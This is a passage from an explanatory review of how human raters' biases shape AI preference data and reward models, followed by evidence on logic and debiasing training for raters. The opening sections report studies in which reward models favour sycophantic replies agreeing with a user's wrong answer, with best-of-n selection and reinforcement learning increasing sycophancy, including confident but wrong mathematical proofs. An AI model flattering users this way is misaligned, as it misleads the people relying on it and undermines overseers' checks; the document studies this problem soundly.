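Bharadwaj and colleagues found a similar jump for list-style formatting. When only one of two answers in a widely used training collection had this formatting, people chose the formatted answer 65.5% of the time. The models tested, which included four reward models trained on that collection, favoured the formatted version of an otherwise similar answer 89.5% of the time. These figures come from different sets of answers, so the comparison is only rough.

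Real reward models don't always score agreement higher, because q can outweigh βa. Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which a user suggests a wrong answer and generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected them. Public reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. The team then had a model write several replies to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more replies made sycophancy more common on prompts where the agreeing replies had scored higher on average, and less common on the rest.

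Sharma and colleagues found that selecting replies with the reward model used to train Claude 2 reduced two forms of sycophancy, but some forms increased during Claude 2's own reinforcement learning. For the hardest misconceptions, they used the reward model to choose the best of 4,096 replies from a model prompted to be sycophantic. About 75% of the chosen replies were still sycophantic, compared with about 25% with an ideal judge that always preferred the truth.

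### Raters with different beliefs

The result r = q + βa is exact only when raters share the belief and weight it equally. When they don't, the reward model is trained on an average of their probabilities. An average of several σ curves isn't a σ curve, so there may be no set of scores that reproduces every comparison.

If two answers are equally good, and 70% of raters favour A's conclusion while 30% favour B's, each with a β of 2, the average belief term is 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 2 = 0.8. But the share who choose A is 0.7 × σ(2) + 0.3 × σ(−2), or about 65%, which corresponds to a score difference of only 0.63. The approximation is much better when beliefs are weak. With a β of 0.4, both methods give about 0.16.

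In an evenly split pool, raters' biases cancel out when two answers are equally good, which is one argument for balancing raters' beliefs. But an even split still shrinks the learned difference when one answer is better. If A is better by 0.5 and β is 2, the two halves choose A with probabilities of 92% and 18%. Their average is 55%, so A still ranks higher, but the learned difference is about 0.21 instead of 0.5.

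According to *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023), standard training on preference labels combines raters' choices in the manner of a Borda count when the raters differ in ways the data doesn't record. A Borda count is a voting rule that ranks each option by how often it beats the others. Shapira and colleagues show that a bias towards agreement still carries over to the reward if the bias is large enough compared with the reward model's average error in predicting the relevant comparisons.

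### How far raters agree with one another

Agreement statistics are often the only quality check published with a set of ratings. In *STATe-of-Thoughts*, Bamberger, Saenger and colleagues (2026) asked 288 people which of two AI-written arguments for banning single-use plastics was more persuasive. The other figures in this table come from the in-house Amazon Web Services team whose ratings Spiliopoulou and colleagues used.

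| What people judged | Raw agreement | Krippendorff's α |
|---|---|---|
| Which argument is more persuasive (Bamberger and colleagues) | 56% (any two raters) | 0.12 |
| Whether the reasoning follows (Spiliopoulou and colleagues) | 87% (all three raters) | 0.14 |
| Whether the answer is correct (same study) | 90% (all three raters) | 0.31 |
| How helpful the answer is (same study) | 68% (all three raters) | 0.47 |

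Raw agreement and α can rank criteria differently. Helpfulness had much lower raw agreement than logic but a much higher α, because helpfulness scores were more spread out. Hosking and colleagues used Gwet's AC1, which is less affected by lopsided scores. AC1 was 0.94 for judging whether an answer refused the request and 0.64 for judging whether it contained a factual error. AC1 values can't be compared directly with α.

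When agreement is low, one person's label is a poor guide to what the next person would choose, but the pooled result can still be reliable. If every pair in the persuasion study had been equally clear-cut, 56% agreement would correspond to a 67–33 split on each pair. Each participant judged 10 of the 50 pairs, so about 58 people saw each one. With a 67–33 split, the majority of a group that size would pick the less popular argument less than 1% of the time.

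Low agreement does not prove that the raters were careless. Persuasiveness depends on the reader, so two people can disagree about it without either making a mistake. But if they disagree about validity, meaning whether a conclusion follows from the same premises, one of them must be wrong.

Pooling raters' labels reduces random disagreement but not a bias the raters share. In the earlier example, where 57% of raters prefer the worse argument because of its conclusion, any two raters agree only 51% of the time. A developer might reasonably respond to such low agreement by hiring more raters, but the majority would then choose the worse argument.

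### Whether better-trained graders do better

Studies of preference data often use better-trained people to check ordinary raters. Hosking and colleagues did this checking themselves and found errors that crowd workers had missed. They knew what the study was about, though, and acknowledge that their ratings were not strictly unbiased. The comparison shows that careful checking finds more factual errors, but it doesn't test whether careful checkers avoid being swayed by a conclusion they like.

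Spiliopoulou and colleagues compared their trained raters with a more expert team on 210 answers. The rank correlation between the teams' average scores was 0.56 for helpfulness, 0.37 for correctness and 0.23 for logic. The teams agreed more on which answers were correct than on which were well reasoned. Logic scores were uniformly high, and this lack of variation may explain part of the gap.

Experts' labels can also look more unanimous than the experts were. In Bhattacharjee and colleagues' study, three authors independently labelled 299 examples, discussed their disagreements, and then finalised their labels. Five experts agreed on a single set of labels for a further 99 examples. Discussion can correct slips, but it can also spread one person's mistaken view to the others. Readers need the labels from before the discussion to know how often the experts would have reached the same answer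 alone.

These comparisons support using trained graders to find factual errors, but none of them tests experts on arguments where their prior beliefs conflict with the logic. The closest evidence on belief bias is still Wolfe and Kurby's finding that better reasoners caught more bad arguments but were just as biased towards their own side.

### Grading without an answer key

Expert grading matters most when nobody knows the right answer in advance, as with an AI-written proof of a new theorem. Shapira and colleagues note that sycophancy occurs even in mathematical proofs, where it can produce confident but wrong answers and increase the need for human auditing. An auditor checking a flawed proof of a theorem they already expect to be true is in the same position as someone reading an invalid argument with a believable conclusion.

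Suppose two mathematicians each grade the same 100 proofs. The first finds a fatal fault in 12 and the second in 10, with 8 proofs in common. They disagree about 6 proofs, and one of them must be wrong about each, so at least 6 of their 200 grades (3%) are errors. The true error rate could be much higher, because both graders could also be wrong about any of the 94 proofs on which they agree.

Graders with the same training and the same expectation that a theorem holds are likely to skip over the same step, which makes it hard to estimate how many faulty proofs both missed. If every reported fault is real and the graders' misses are independent, a statistician could estimate the total by multiplying the number each grader found and dividing by the number both found. This gives about 12 × 10 / 8 = 15 faulty proofs, one more than the 14 they found between them. If another 10 proofs contained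 a gap that both graders overlooked because of their shared training and expectations, these counts would be the same.

Adding a third expert with the same expectations would help less than one would expect from the numbers. The developer could plant proofs with known faults, as a rating team can do with simpler arguments, but this would measure only how well the graders catch faults of a similar kind and difficulty. For other faults, the developer needs a check that doesn't depend on what the graders believe, such as a version of the proof that a computer can verify.

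## Trials of logic instruction

If raters misjudge logic because they never learned the rules, a rating team could teach them. Researchers have tried written instructions, diagrams, practice with feedback and whole university courses. Teaching could make people better at telling valid arguments from invalid ones, or it could make them less influenced by whether they believe the conclusion. It can do the first without the second, in which case trained raters would catch more faults overall but still be too lenient with conclusions they accept.

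### Separating the two outcomes

Suppose that before training, a group of raters has a d′ of 1 for all arguments, with a criterion of −0.9 for believable conclusions and 0.6 for unbelievable ones. The gap between the two criteria is about as wide as in the Plymouth experiments. The table shows the share of arguments they would accept after three changes.

| | Valid, believable | Invalid, believable | Valid, unbelievable | Invalid, unbelievable |
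|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 92% | 66% | 46% | 14% |
| Better discrimination (d′ rises to 2) | 97% | 46% | 66% | 5% |
| No belief effect (both criteria become −0.15) | 74% | 36% | 74% | 36% |
| Stricter throughout (both criteria rise by 0.75) | 74% | 36% | 20% | 3% |

The raters accept fewer invalid arguments with believable conclusions in all three cases, so a trial that measured only this error would appear to succeed each time. But raters who only become stricter are no more accurate overall. With equal numbers of each kind of argument, they go from 65% correct to 64%, compared with 78% for raters who get better at telling valid arguments from invalid ones and 69% for raters whose belief effect is removed.

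The last two rows are identical for believable conclusions, so researchers must also test people on unbelievable ones to tell whether training made belief matter less or just made people reject more conclusions.

### Written instructions

The form of teaching that takes the least effort is a page of explanation before the task. *How to Get Rid of the Belief Bias* (Macchi, Poli and colleagues, 2019) compares results from three earlier studies. The first, the original Plymouth experiment, used ordinary instructions. In the second, from 1992, Newstead and colleagues gave participants a long explanation of logical validity and necessity. The third was a 1994 attempt to repeat that result with the same instructions. The figures cover believable conclusions only, and the last two columns are calculated from the acceptance rates.

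| Study | Accepted valid arguments | Accepted invalid arguments | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1983, ordinary instructions | 92% | 92% | 0 | −1.41 |
| 1992, long instructions | 75% | 17% | 1.63 | 0.14 |
| 1994, same long instructions | 81% | 44% | 1.03 | −0.36 |

The explanation seems to have helped a lot, but the 1983 students are a poor comparison group. In the 1992 study, even participants who did not get the long instructions rejected half the invalid arguments, which suggests they were unusually able. Macchi and colleagues also point out that the instructions told people to reject a conclusion unless they were "absolutely sure" of it. This may have made participants stricter with every argument, and they did accept fewer valid ones.

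*Debiasing by instruction* (Evans, Newstead, Allen and Pollard, 1994) tested whether instructions could reduce belief bias. In the first experiment, belief bias persisted even though the instructions emphasised logical necessity. The second copied the 1992 procedure exactly, including some reasoning problems with neutral conclusions, and belief still had a significant effect. A third used elaborated instructions that did not specifically mention logical necessity, and these reduced the effect of belief. Evans and colleagues concluded that elaborate instructions can reduce belief bias but not eliminate it.

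It is hard to tell which part of the instructions helped. Ghasemi and colleagues credit a fuller explanation and a stronger emphasis on necessity, but this doesn't match the original description of the third experiment. In *Debiasing Reasoning*, a doctoral thesis on reducing belief bias, Crane (2015) says that the successful instructions also explained the exact logical meaning of words such as "some". In logic, "some dogs are vicious" is true even if all dogs are vicious, but in conversation it usually suggests that others are not. A reader who doesn't know the logical meaning may misjudge an argument even when their beliefs have no influence.

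Crane also reports that Heit and Rotello repeated the instruction experiment in 2014 and analysed it with signal detection theory. The instructions changed people's readiness to say "valid" but not their ability to tell valid arguments from invalid ones. Belief also acts mostly on this readiness, so good instructions could still reduce the bias by making people more similar in how readily they call believable and unbelievable conclusions valid. But instructions could also make people less ready to say "valid" by the same amount for both, which would leave the bias unchanged.

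### Diagrams and practice

Diagrams let people check an argument without relying on how it sounds. For example, it is invalid to argue that whales are mammals because every mammal breathes air and whales breathe air. To draw the first premise, a rater puts a circle for mammals inside a larger circle for air-breathers. The second premise puts whales somewhere in the larger circle, but the rater can draw them outside the smaller one without contradicting either premise, so the conclusion doesn't follow.

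In 2009, Prowse Turner and Thompson taught people to draw such diagrams and gave them five practice syllogisms. According to Crane, trained participants then did better on 16 further syllogisms, especially at recognising which conclusions had to follow from the premises. They also estimated their overall score more accurately than untrained participants. But their confidence in each answer didn't predict any better whether it was right, so a rating team couldn't use it to decide which labels to check.

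The trial is evidence only for better discrimination, because its syllogisms weren't designed to set logic against belief. Crane doubts that the technique would be strong enough to overcome a bias as large as belief bias.

Stephens, Dunn and colleagues (2020) varied believability in *A test of two processes*. Participants judged arguments before and after a lesson in logic, which combined explanatory slides with practice problems and immediate feedback. *Supplementary data for a test of two processes* (2020) includes a separate set of arguments for each round.

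Ghasemi and colleagues report that after the lesson, participants accepted more valid arguments and fewer invalid ones. If participants had only become stricter or more lenient, both rates would have moved in the same direction, so this is good evidence that they got better at telling valid arguments from invalid ones. But everyone had the lesson, so some of the gain may have come from practice. Crane describes a 1978 experiment by Johnson-Laird and Steedman in which people did better at drawing conclusions from premises when they repeated the task two weeks later.

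### The effect of stronger training

Ghasemi and colleagues adapted the lesson for their 2025 experiments. The first involved 202 students at two Australian universities, who took part online in a single session of about 50 minutes. Each student judged 32 arguments before the lesson and 32 with different content afterwards. Students were cued to assume the premises and judge validity on half of the arguments, and to judge only whether the conclusion was believable on the rest.

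The lesson covered four forms of argument built on a rule, "if p then q". A diagram with a circle for p inside a larger circle for q shows why two of them are valid. Anything in the p circle must be in the q circle, and anything outside the q circle must be outside the p circle. The other two forms are invalid because a case can be in the q circle without being in the p circle. After the slides, students judged 12 practice arguments containing nonsense words, such as "the music was fott", so that their beliefs could not guide them.

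| Form | Second premise | Conclusion | Valid? | Correct in practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modus ponens | p | q | Yes | 90% |
| Modus tollens | not q | not p | Yes | 72% |
| Affirming the consequent | q | p | No | 54% |
| Denying the antecedent | not p | not q | No | 52% |

Overall accuracy was 67%, but the students did little better than guessing on the two fallacies. They received feedback on each practice answer and a summary of their scores before the final round, so they may have learned from their mistakes.

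The researchers measured improvement by comparing two kinds of invalid argument, like the pair about the tumor in their earlier work. The conclusion matches the first premise in a tempting fallacy but not in an untempting one. Before the lesson, students asked to judge validity accepted tempting fallacies 81 percentage points more often than untempting ones. They also accepted valid arguments 81 points more often than plainly invalid ones, so they were treating tempting fallacies much as if they were valid.

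After the lesson, the gap between the two kinds of fallacy fell to 50 points, while the gap between valid and plainly invalid arguments barely changed, at 78 points. The students became more likely to reject the tempting fallacies and still recognized the valid forms.

In the second experiment, 130 students took a narrower and more demanding lesson. It covered only modus ponens and affirming the consequent, and included the untempting and plainly invalid versions that the first lesson had left out. Students who scored below 90% in practice had to repeat the lesson, taking it at most three times in total. Ninety-eight reached the target, and average practice accuracy was 90%. In logic judgments, the gap between tempting and untempting fallacies fell from 93 points to 21, while the gap between valid and plainly invalid arguments stayed near 100.

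This is one of the clearest improvements in discrimination from any short lesson. Leaving out the 32 students who never reached the target barely changed the results. But the experiments had no untrained group, and the final round came immediately after the lesson, so they can't show how much of the gain came from the teaching or how long it lasted.

Averaged over both rounds of the second experiment, students were about 43 percentage points more likely to accept a believable conclusion than an unbelievable one, even though they were cued to judge only the logic. They learned to recognise a fallacy from the lesson, but the analysis found no reliable change in the effect of belief afterwards.

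In the first experiment, the overall belief effect was probably about 37 points, although the paper prints 27, which lies outside its own interval of 30 to 44. The effect changed between rounds. The coefficients imply that the odds of accepting a believable conclusion were about seven times the odds for an unbelievable one in one round, and nearly four times in the other. Ghasemi and colleagues don't say in their discussion of this result which round had the larger effect. It can't be inferred from the positive coefficient, because they report positive coefficients both for gaps that shrank after training and for gaps that grew.

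Even if belief had less effect on students' judgments of logic after the lesson, it would be hard to attribute that drop to the lesson. The effect of belief changed by a similar amount when students judged believability, where relying on belief was correct. Tiredness or a general change in how they approached the task could have affected both kinds of judgment.

Better discrimination can still reduce the number of mistakes that belief causes. Suppose students accept a fallacy 75% of the time when they believe its conclusion and 25% of the time when they don't. The odds of acceptance are then nine times as high when they believe the conclusion. If training lowers the rates to 25% and about 4%, the odds ratio is still nine, so an analysis of odds would show no change in the effect of belief. But the gap between the two rates shrinks from 50 percentage points to about 21. A rating team might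 reasonably welcome this, even though the larger gap would return on any fallacy the raters hadn't learned.

### Feedback without a lesson

Telling people which of their answers were wrong would take less time than teaching them every kind of fallacy. In a 2013 study by Ball, which Crane describes, such feedback reduced belief bias almost immediately, though people who got no feedback also improved somewhat. Ball used traditional accuracy scores, so the results don't show whether people reasoned better or became more reluctant to say "valid".

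Crane ran a similar trial using signal detection measures. She randomly assigned 48 students to receive feedback or none, and tested them on 16 syllogisms in each of five sessions, held on alternate days over two weeks. In the second, third and fourth sessions only, the feedback group saw the word "correct" or "incorrect" after each answer, with no explanation.

Neither feedback nor the number of sessions had a significant effect on discrimination, which Crane calculated from the hit and false-alarm rates together. The acceptance rates alone suggest that feedback worked, because students who received it accepted fewer invalid conclusions as the sessions went on, while the others showed no such change. Students were more accurate with unbelievable conclusions than with believable ones, and they applied a looser criterion to the believable ones.

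The trial was small, and each session's 16 problems included only about four of each kind, so it could have missed a modest benefit. It is still useful because, unlike most of the short trials, it had a randomly assigned control group and tested people after feedback had stopped. Telling people only that an answer is wrong may also be too little help. Crane cites work by Roberts and Newton suggesting that feedback works better when it includes the correct answer. But a validity judgment has only two possible answers, so people told "incorrect" can already infer the correct one, though they aren't told why it is correct.

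### Knowing a rule and applying it

People can understand a rule and still test it incorrectly. In the selection task, four cards each have a letter on one side and a number on the other. The visible sides are A, L, 3 and 7, and the rule is "if there is an A on one side, there is a 3 on the other". Finding out whether the rule is false requires turning over the A and the 7, because an A with any number other than 3 would break it. Most people choose the A and the 3.

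Macchi and colleagues describe an experiment by Bagassi and Macchi in which only 13% of people trained in logic solved this task, compared with 5% of untrained people. Many of the trained people could work out when an "if" statement is true or false but didn't see which card could show that the statement was false.

Some researchers have therefore taught people to resist the tempting answer as well as find the right one. Crane describes a 2002 trial by Moutier, Angeard and Houdé on a task where people tend to choose whatever the rule mentions. General logic training had no effect, but training people to suppress the tempting response improved their answers.

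Moutier and Houdé found a similar result a year later with a probability problem. Participants read about Linda, an outspoken woman concerned with discrimination, and chose whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Many people choose the second, which can't be more likely because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. Explaining the logic helped little, even after the experimenters had checked that participants understood it. Participants made significantly fewer errors when the lesson also explained why their first answer was misleading and had them repeat the explanation.

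Both trials had comparison groups, but neither asked people to judge whether an argument was valid. They suggest that a lesson for raters should include an invalid argument whose conclusion the raters accept, and explain why the argument seems right. Lessons that use nonsense words omit this explanation because their conclusions aren't tempting to believe.

After training, people can answer correctly without slow thinking. Ghasemi and colleagues describe an experiment by Boissin and others that used problems from the cognitive reflection test, where an appealing first answer is usually wrong. Participants gave one answer under time pressure while keeping something else in mind, then a second without either constraint. Half of them received a short explanation of the problems between two rounds. This training improved the fast answers, and most people who got a problem right had done so with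 their first answer.

This is encouraging for rating work, where people may have little time for each output. However, the test consists of puzzles with a single correct answer, so it doesn't show that trained people can quickly judge whether a conclusion follows. Ghasemi and colleagues' own results also call for caution, because when students judged whether conclusions were believable, the gap between tempting and untempting fallacies was 46 points before the first lesson and 37 afterwards, a drop that could be due to chance. The more demanding lesson didn't reliably reduce the gap either.

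Ghasemi and colleagues argue from this result that people respond to matching words rather than sensing validity. The result also suggests that people apply what they have learned about logic mainly when the question calls for it. A rater choosing the better of two answers may never think to apply it, although judging quality differs from judging believability.

### University courses

A semester of logic gives students far more practice than a set of slides does, but its effects are harder to measure because students choose their courses, and those who enjoy or are good at formal reasoning may be more likely to take logic. Suppose logic students score 60% before the course and 70% after it, while other students go from 50% to 57% over the same months. The groups differ by 13 points at the end, but they already differed by 10 at the start, so teaching could plausibly explain at most the remaining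 3.

Macchi and colleagues compared 80 students who had taken a 64-hour logic course with 50 who had taken none, all at the same Italian university. The researchers did not test the students before the course or decide who took it. Everyone judged two syllogisms. The valid one concluded that all humans are mortal. The invalid one concluded that all roses are flowers from the premises that all flowers fade and all roses fade.

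Almost everyone accepted the valid argument, but only 8 of the logic students (10%) and 2 of the others (4%) judged the invalid one correctly. The difference wasn't statistically significant, and the data are compatible with anything from a slight disadvantage for logic students to an advantage of about 15 percentage points.

The logic students did poorly even though they answered the questions at the end of their logic exam, when they should have been well prepared. Selection is also unlikely to explain the result, since it would be expected to favour them. Macchi and colleagues argue that the students had the necessary skill but didn't realise the question called for it. The question asked only whether the conclusion followed from the premises, and the students already knew that roses are flowers.

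They tested this by rewording the question for other students. When asked whether one could infer the conclusion "following the criteria of Logic", 67% of logic students answered correctly, compared with 41% of untrained students. The course may have caused this difference, or the students who took it may already have differed from those who didn't. When students were asked whether the conclusion "necessarily" followed, the difference was smaller (77% compared with 66%) and not statistically significant.

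Neither experiment can show whether the course made people less influenced by belief. Both syllogisms in the first experiment had believable conclusions, and the second experiment used only the invalid one. Students could have accepted that syllogism because they believed its conclusion or because they thought its form was valid. To tell which, the researchers would have needed to test the same form with an unbelievable conclusion.

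Crane gives another reason a course might fail to change people's answers. She cites Cheng, Holyoak and others (1986) for the view that people benefit only when they both learn the abstract principles and practise applying them to the particular task. If so, general logic lessons would help raters less than lessons that use the kind of output they will rate.

### Applying logic training to AI outputs

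None of these trials used political arguments or text written by an AI system, and most tested people soon after the lesson. Ghasemi and colleagues cite studies in which training against other reasoning errors still helped several months later, but those studies don't show that people remember how to recognise an invalid argument. The short trials tested new content, but usually in the same few argument forms the lesson had covered. In Ghasemi's first experiment, students also judged some forms the lesson had left out. Their answers to these improved little, though they already rejected most of them.

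How people record their judgments may also matter. *Effects of training and instruction on analytic and belief-based reasoning processes* (2009) reports a trial that taught people the law of large numbers, the statistical principle that larger samples are generally more reliable. Afterwards, belief bias disappeared when people wrote a justification for their view of an argument's strength, but persisted when they used a rating scale. An added instruction to set the content aside made no difference. Most raters of AI outputs use scales or choose between answers, so training may help them less than it helps people who have to explain their judgments.

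Long answers would also require people to find the form of an argument in ordinary prose, a skill the lessons barely touch. Suppose a chatbot writes, "The site slows down whenever the database is overloaded. It slowed down this morning, so the database must have been overloaded." This is affirming the consequent, but the word "if" never appears, and the two sentences may be in the middle of several pages. A rater who already suspects the database has little reason to check the inference.

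A rater who does recognise the form could still make the opposite mistake and reject a good argument. The lessons taught people to reject this form because the premises don't guarantee the conclusion. But if overloads cause most slowdowns, and the chatbot had written only that the database was "probably" overloaded, the same reasoning would be a sensible diagnosis. Raters therefore also need to learn to tell whether an answer claims certainty or only likelihood.

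## Trials of training against motivated reasoning

Knowing the rules of logic doesn't help raters much if they apply them only to unwelcome answers, so psychologists have also tried to make people less one-sided by teaching them to look for whatever counts against their current view. Rewarding accuracy alone may not be enough, because people who don't know how they are biased can try harder in the wrong way.

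### Considering the opposite

In *Considering the opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) traced several biases to one cause, people's failure to think of possibilities that conflict with their current beliefs. If that is right, prompting people to think of those possibilities should reduce these biases.

Researchers ran two experiments to test whether considering the opposite reduces bias. One was about how people assess new evidence on social issues, as in the 1979 experiment on partisans by Lord, Ross and Lepper, and the other was about how people test their impressions of someone's personality. In both, the researchers told some participants to consider the opposite and showed others materials that made the opposite possibility more noticeable. For comparison, they told others to be as fair and unbiased as possible. Considering the opposite reduced bias more than the instruction to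 be fair did.

That comparison helps to rule out the possibility that participants improved only because they toned down their ratings to please the researchers. An instruction to be fair makes it obvious what the researchers hope to see, so if participants were trying to please them, that instruction should have worked at least as well. It may have done worse because it gives people nothing specific to do, and most people already think they are fairer than average.

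A supporter of gun control who reads a favourable study might apply the strategy by asking whether the same method would have convinced them if the result had gone the other way. People can overcorrect when they do this, because prior belief is sometimes a good reason to distrust a result, such as a finding that smoking is harmless.

When judging validity, raters can avoid this problem with a strict version of the strategy, in which they suppose that the conclusion is false and ask whether the premises could still be true. The premises could still be true in the argument that whales are mammals because they breathe air, but not in the one about mammary glands. According to the theory of mental models, people skip this search for a counterexample when they find a conclusion believable.

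A looser version, in which the rater lists reasons why the conclusion might be false, would be a poor test of validity because a valid argument can have a false conclusion. Lord and colleagues studied how people judge evidence and personality, so their results don't show whether people can use the strict version.

The strategy of generating contrary reasons has also worked with experts, though they were estimating a number rather than judging an argument. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer studied anchoring, in which a number people have just seen pulls their own estimate towards it. When experts in a real-world setting listed arguments against the number, it had less effect on their estimates.

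### A game and a video

Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues (2015) tested longer training in *Debiasing Decisions*, which was funded by a US intelligence research agency. They randomly assigned people to watch a 30-minute video or play a computer game for about an hour. In the game, the player searches for a missing neighbour and makes decisions where biased thinking is tempting. After each level, experts explain the biases, and the player learns how biased their choices were and practises on new problems with immediate feedback. The video explains the same biases and suggests ways to avoid them, but includes no practice or feedback.

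In the first experiment, 243 people completed the training session, and 196 of them took another test eight weeks later. The table shows how far each bias fell from its level before training, as a standardised effect size (d).

| Bias | Game, straight after | Game, 8 weeks | Video, straight after | Video, 8 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmation bias | 1.09 | 0.58 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Bias blind spot (seeing oneself as less biased than others) | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
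| Fundamental attribution error (explaining behaviour by character and neglecting circumstances) | 1.12 | 0.72 | 0.38 | 0.52 |

Average scores across the three biases fell by 46% immediately after the game and were still 35% lower eight weeks later. The video reduced them by 19% immediately and 20% at eight weeks. A second experiment used a different game and video and covered three other biases, including anchoring. Both again reduced the overall score, and much of the reduction remained after 12 weeks.

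The very large values of d may not be comparable with those from other trials. For some results, the printed statistics imply that the researchers divided the average change by how much the change varied from person to person. This can give a large d for a small improvement if most people improve by a similar amount. Trials that compare trained and untrained people usually divide by how much people's scores vary, which can give a quite different figure.

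Everyone in these experiments also received some training, so part of the improvement could have come from retaking the test. *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions* (Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet, 2021) describes work by Rhodes and others that included an unrelated video for comparison. People who watched that video were less biased eight weeks later than right after watching it, though the games reduced bias more. In a second experiment by the same researchers, no game did better after 12 weeks than a video about the biases.

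Morewedge and colleagues also tested whether people could recognise the biases and tell them apart. On a scale from 0 to 100, the video raised scores from 35 to 69 and the game raised them from 36 to 59, yet people who watched the video remained more biased than those who played the game. A rating team that used a quiz on definitions to evaluate its training could therefore choose the less effective course.

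### What counted as confirmation bias

The confirmation bias in these trials mainly concerned how people test a hypothesis. For example, a baker makes a cake with margarine, honey and brown flour instead of the usual ingredients. It turns out well, and the baker wants to know whether the honey was responsible. The game teaches players to make another cake with sugar instead of honey and keep everything else the same. People are often tempted to keep the honey and change something else, which is a weaker test of the honey's effect.

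People can make this mistake about honey without holding any view on it. A rater with strong views on abortion who reads an argument about it has a different task, which is to decide whether the argument already on the page is sound. The training is more relevant when raters look things up, since it could lead them to search for evidence that an answer is wrong as well as evidence that it is right.

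Morewedge and colleagues found signs that the training carried over to other problems. They tested six forms of confirmation bias, three of which the game taught. The effect on the taught forms was 0.78 straight after the game and 0.24 eight weeks later. The effect on the untaught forms was 0.79 and then 0.65, so the benefit lasted at least as well without a specific lesson.

However, it is unclear whether all three of those forms were untaught. Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019), in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, say that the same game teaches the four-card selection task, and they cite a 1968 paper by the psychologist Peter Wason. The 2015 paper cites Wason's paper for one of the three forms. If the 2019 description is correct, some of the apparent transfer came from a task that players had practised.

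Korteling and colleagues make the broader criticism that people may be learning only a narrow technique. When given a hypothesis to test, they remember to look for disconfirming evidence, but they may still interpret and recall information in ways that favour their beliefs. People rely more on those untrained habits when they judge an argument they already agree with.

### A decision in the classroom

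Sellier and colleagues tested whether the game would affect a decision when nothing reminded people of the training. Graduate business students in Paris volunteered for a free training session and also worked on a case study in a regular class, without being told that the two were connected. The analysis covered 290 students who were sure they had not seen the case before.

In the case, each student ran a motor racing team and had to decide whether to race on a cold day. The prize money favoured racing as long as engine failure was unlikely. One graph showed the temperatures at which engines had failed, which seemed inconclusive on its own. A second graph showed the temperatures of races without failures. Students had to compare the two to see that the engine would almost certainly fail, which made withdrawing the better choice.

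In *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, 72.2% of the 108 students who hadn't yet trained chose to race, compared with 58.8% of the 182 who had. The difference of 13 percentage points is a relative reduction of 19%, the figure in the published abstract. (One version of the full paper gives 29%, which doesn't match its own results.) Given the size of the groups, the true difference could plausibly be from about 2 to 24 points.

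If the training caused the whole difference, it changed the decision of about 13 in every 100 students, which could still be worthwhile for an hour and a half of training. Korteling and colleagues dismiss the result as an effect on only 19% of the students, but 19% is the relative reduction, not the share of students affected.

It is less certain that the training caused the difference, because students chose their own sessions. Better decision-makers might have signed up earlier, and the trained group scored slightly higher on a test of cognitive reflection. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for those scores and for grades. They also looked at the 50 students who played the game within a day before or after the case, since these students should have been more alike. Among them, 50% of trained students chose to race, compared with 86% of untrained ones. This makes self-selection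 a less likely explanation, though the group is small.

The evidence that the effect lasted is weaker. Among the 57 students who had trained more than six weeks earlier, 63% chose to race. That isn't reliably different from the 57% among more recently trained students, so the researchers found no sign that the effect had faded. But this group's 9-point difference from untrained students could easily be due to chance.

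Students also had to justify their decisions in writing. Those who had trained gave fewer reasons for racing than those who had not (an average of 1.45 compared with 2.07), but about the same number against it (1.23 compared with 1.08). If the training had worked by making people consider the opposite, one would expect a clearer rise in reasons against racing. The written reasons may not show how students decided, though, because people can decide first and find reasons afterwards.

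The right answer in this case was also the cautious one, so students who had merely become warier after the training would have done better too. Sellier and colleagues considered this possibility. They found that trained students were less confident in their decisions, but the effect of training was still statistically significant, though narrowly, after adjusting for confidence. However, confidence is an imperfect measure of caution, because someone can be sure that the safe option is best. A second case in which the data supported racing would have been a better test.

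### Professionals and longer courses

Most AI raters are not business students, and some are specialists. *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts* (Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of training for experts who assess threats such as floods and terrorism for a European government. The 40-minute session combined an explanation of biases with a group exercise on the motor racing case. The researchers tested 71 analysts, 56 of whom gave usable answers, and 118 master's students.

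The analysts showed less confirmation bias than the students, on questions about national risks and on unrelated ones. The researchers had expected an advantage only within the analysts' own field. Training reduced confirmation bias by a similar amount in both groups, but afterwards analysts still gave the biased answer to at least 35% of the items, and students to at least 45%. The study had no untrained group, so practice with the questions may again explain some of the change. The questions concerned hypothesis testing, so the analysts' advantage doesn't conflict with Wolfe and Kurby's finding that better reasoners were just as biased when judging arguments.

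In both groups, people who considered themselves less biased than others scored about the same on confirmation bias as everyone else. A company therefore can't identify which raters need training by asking them how biased they are.

Across a wider range of trials, the average benefit is much smaller than the results for the game suggest. Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases*, found 54 randomised trials with 10,941 participants. They combined 41 of the trials and estimated an improvement of 0.26 standard deviations over control groups. If scores follow a bell curve, this puts the average trained student ahead of about 60% of untrained ones. All the trials had an unclear or high risk of methodological bias, and trials with disappointing results may have gone unpublished.

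Longer courses may achieve more. *Critical Thinking Classes Can Debias Reasoning* (Bishop et al., 2026) compared students who had a semester of critical thinking training with students in philosophy classes without it. The training reduced four biases, with effects that were above 0.80 and lasted up to 16 months. The course taught rules of reasoning and then had students practise them in contexts where people often fail to apply them. This could address the problem that Macchi and colleagues identified in logic students, who had the necessary skill but didn't realise when to use it. But the study measured errors in applying the rules, so it doesn't show that students became stricter in judging arguments whose conclusions they liked.

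### Learning to spot fallacies

Another approach is to teach people common logical fallacies. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling the Root of Misinformation by Teaching Laypeople about Logical Fallacies*, built LFTutor, a language-model tutor. It discusses a fallacious statement with someone who believes it and tries to help them see the flaw by asking questions.

The tutor divides an argument into its claim, the evidence for it, and the assumption that links the two. In the argument that a candidate is unsuitable because a friend of his was involved in scandals, the weak part is the assumption that a friend's scandals show that the candidate is incompetent. The tutor first clears up any confusion about the flaw, then asks for missing evidence, then challenges unstated assumptions. It argues against the learner directly only when their argument is complete but still faulty. A second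 model checks that each reply follows the chosen approach.

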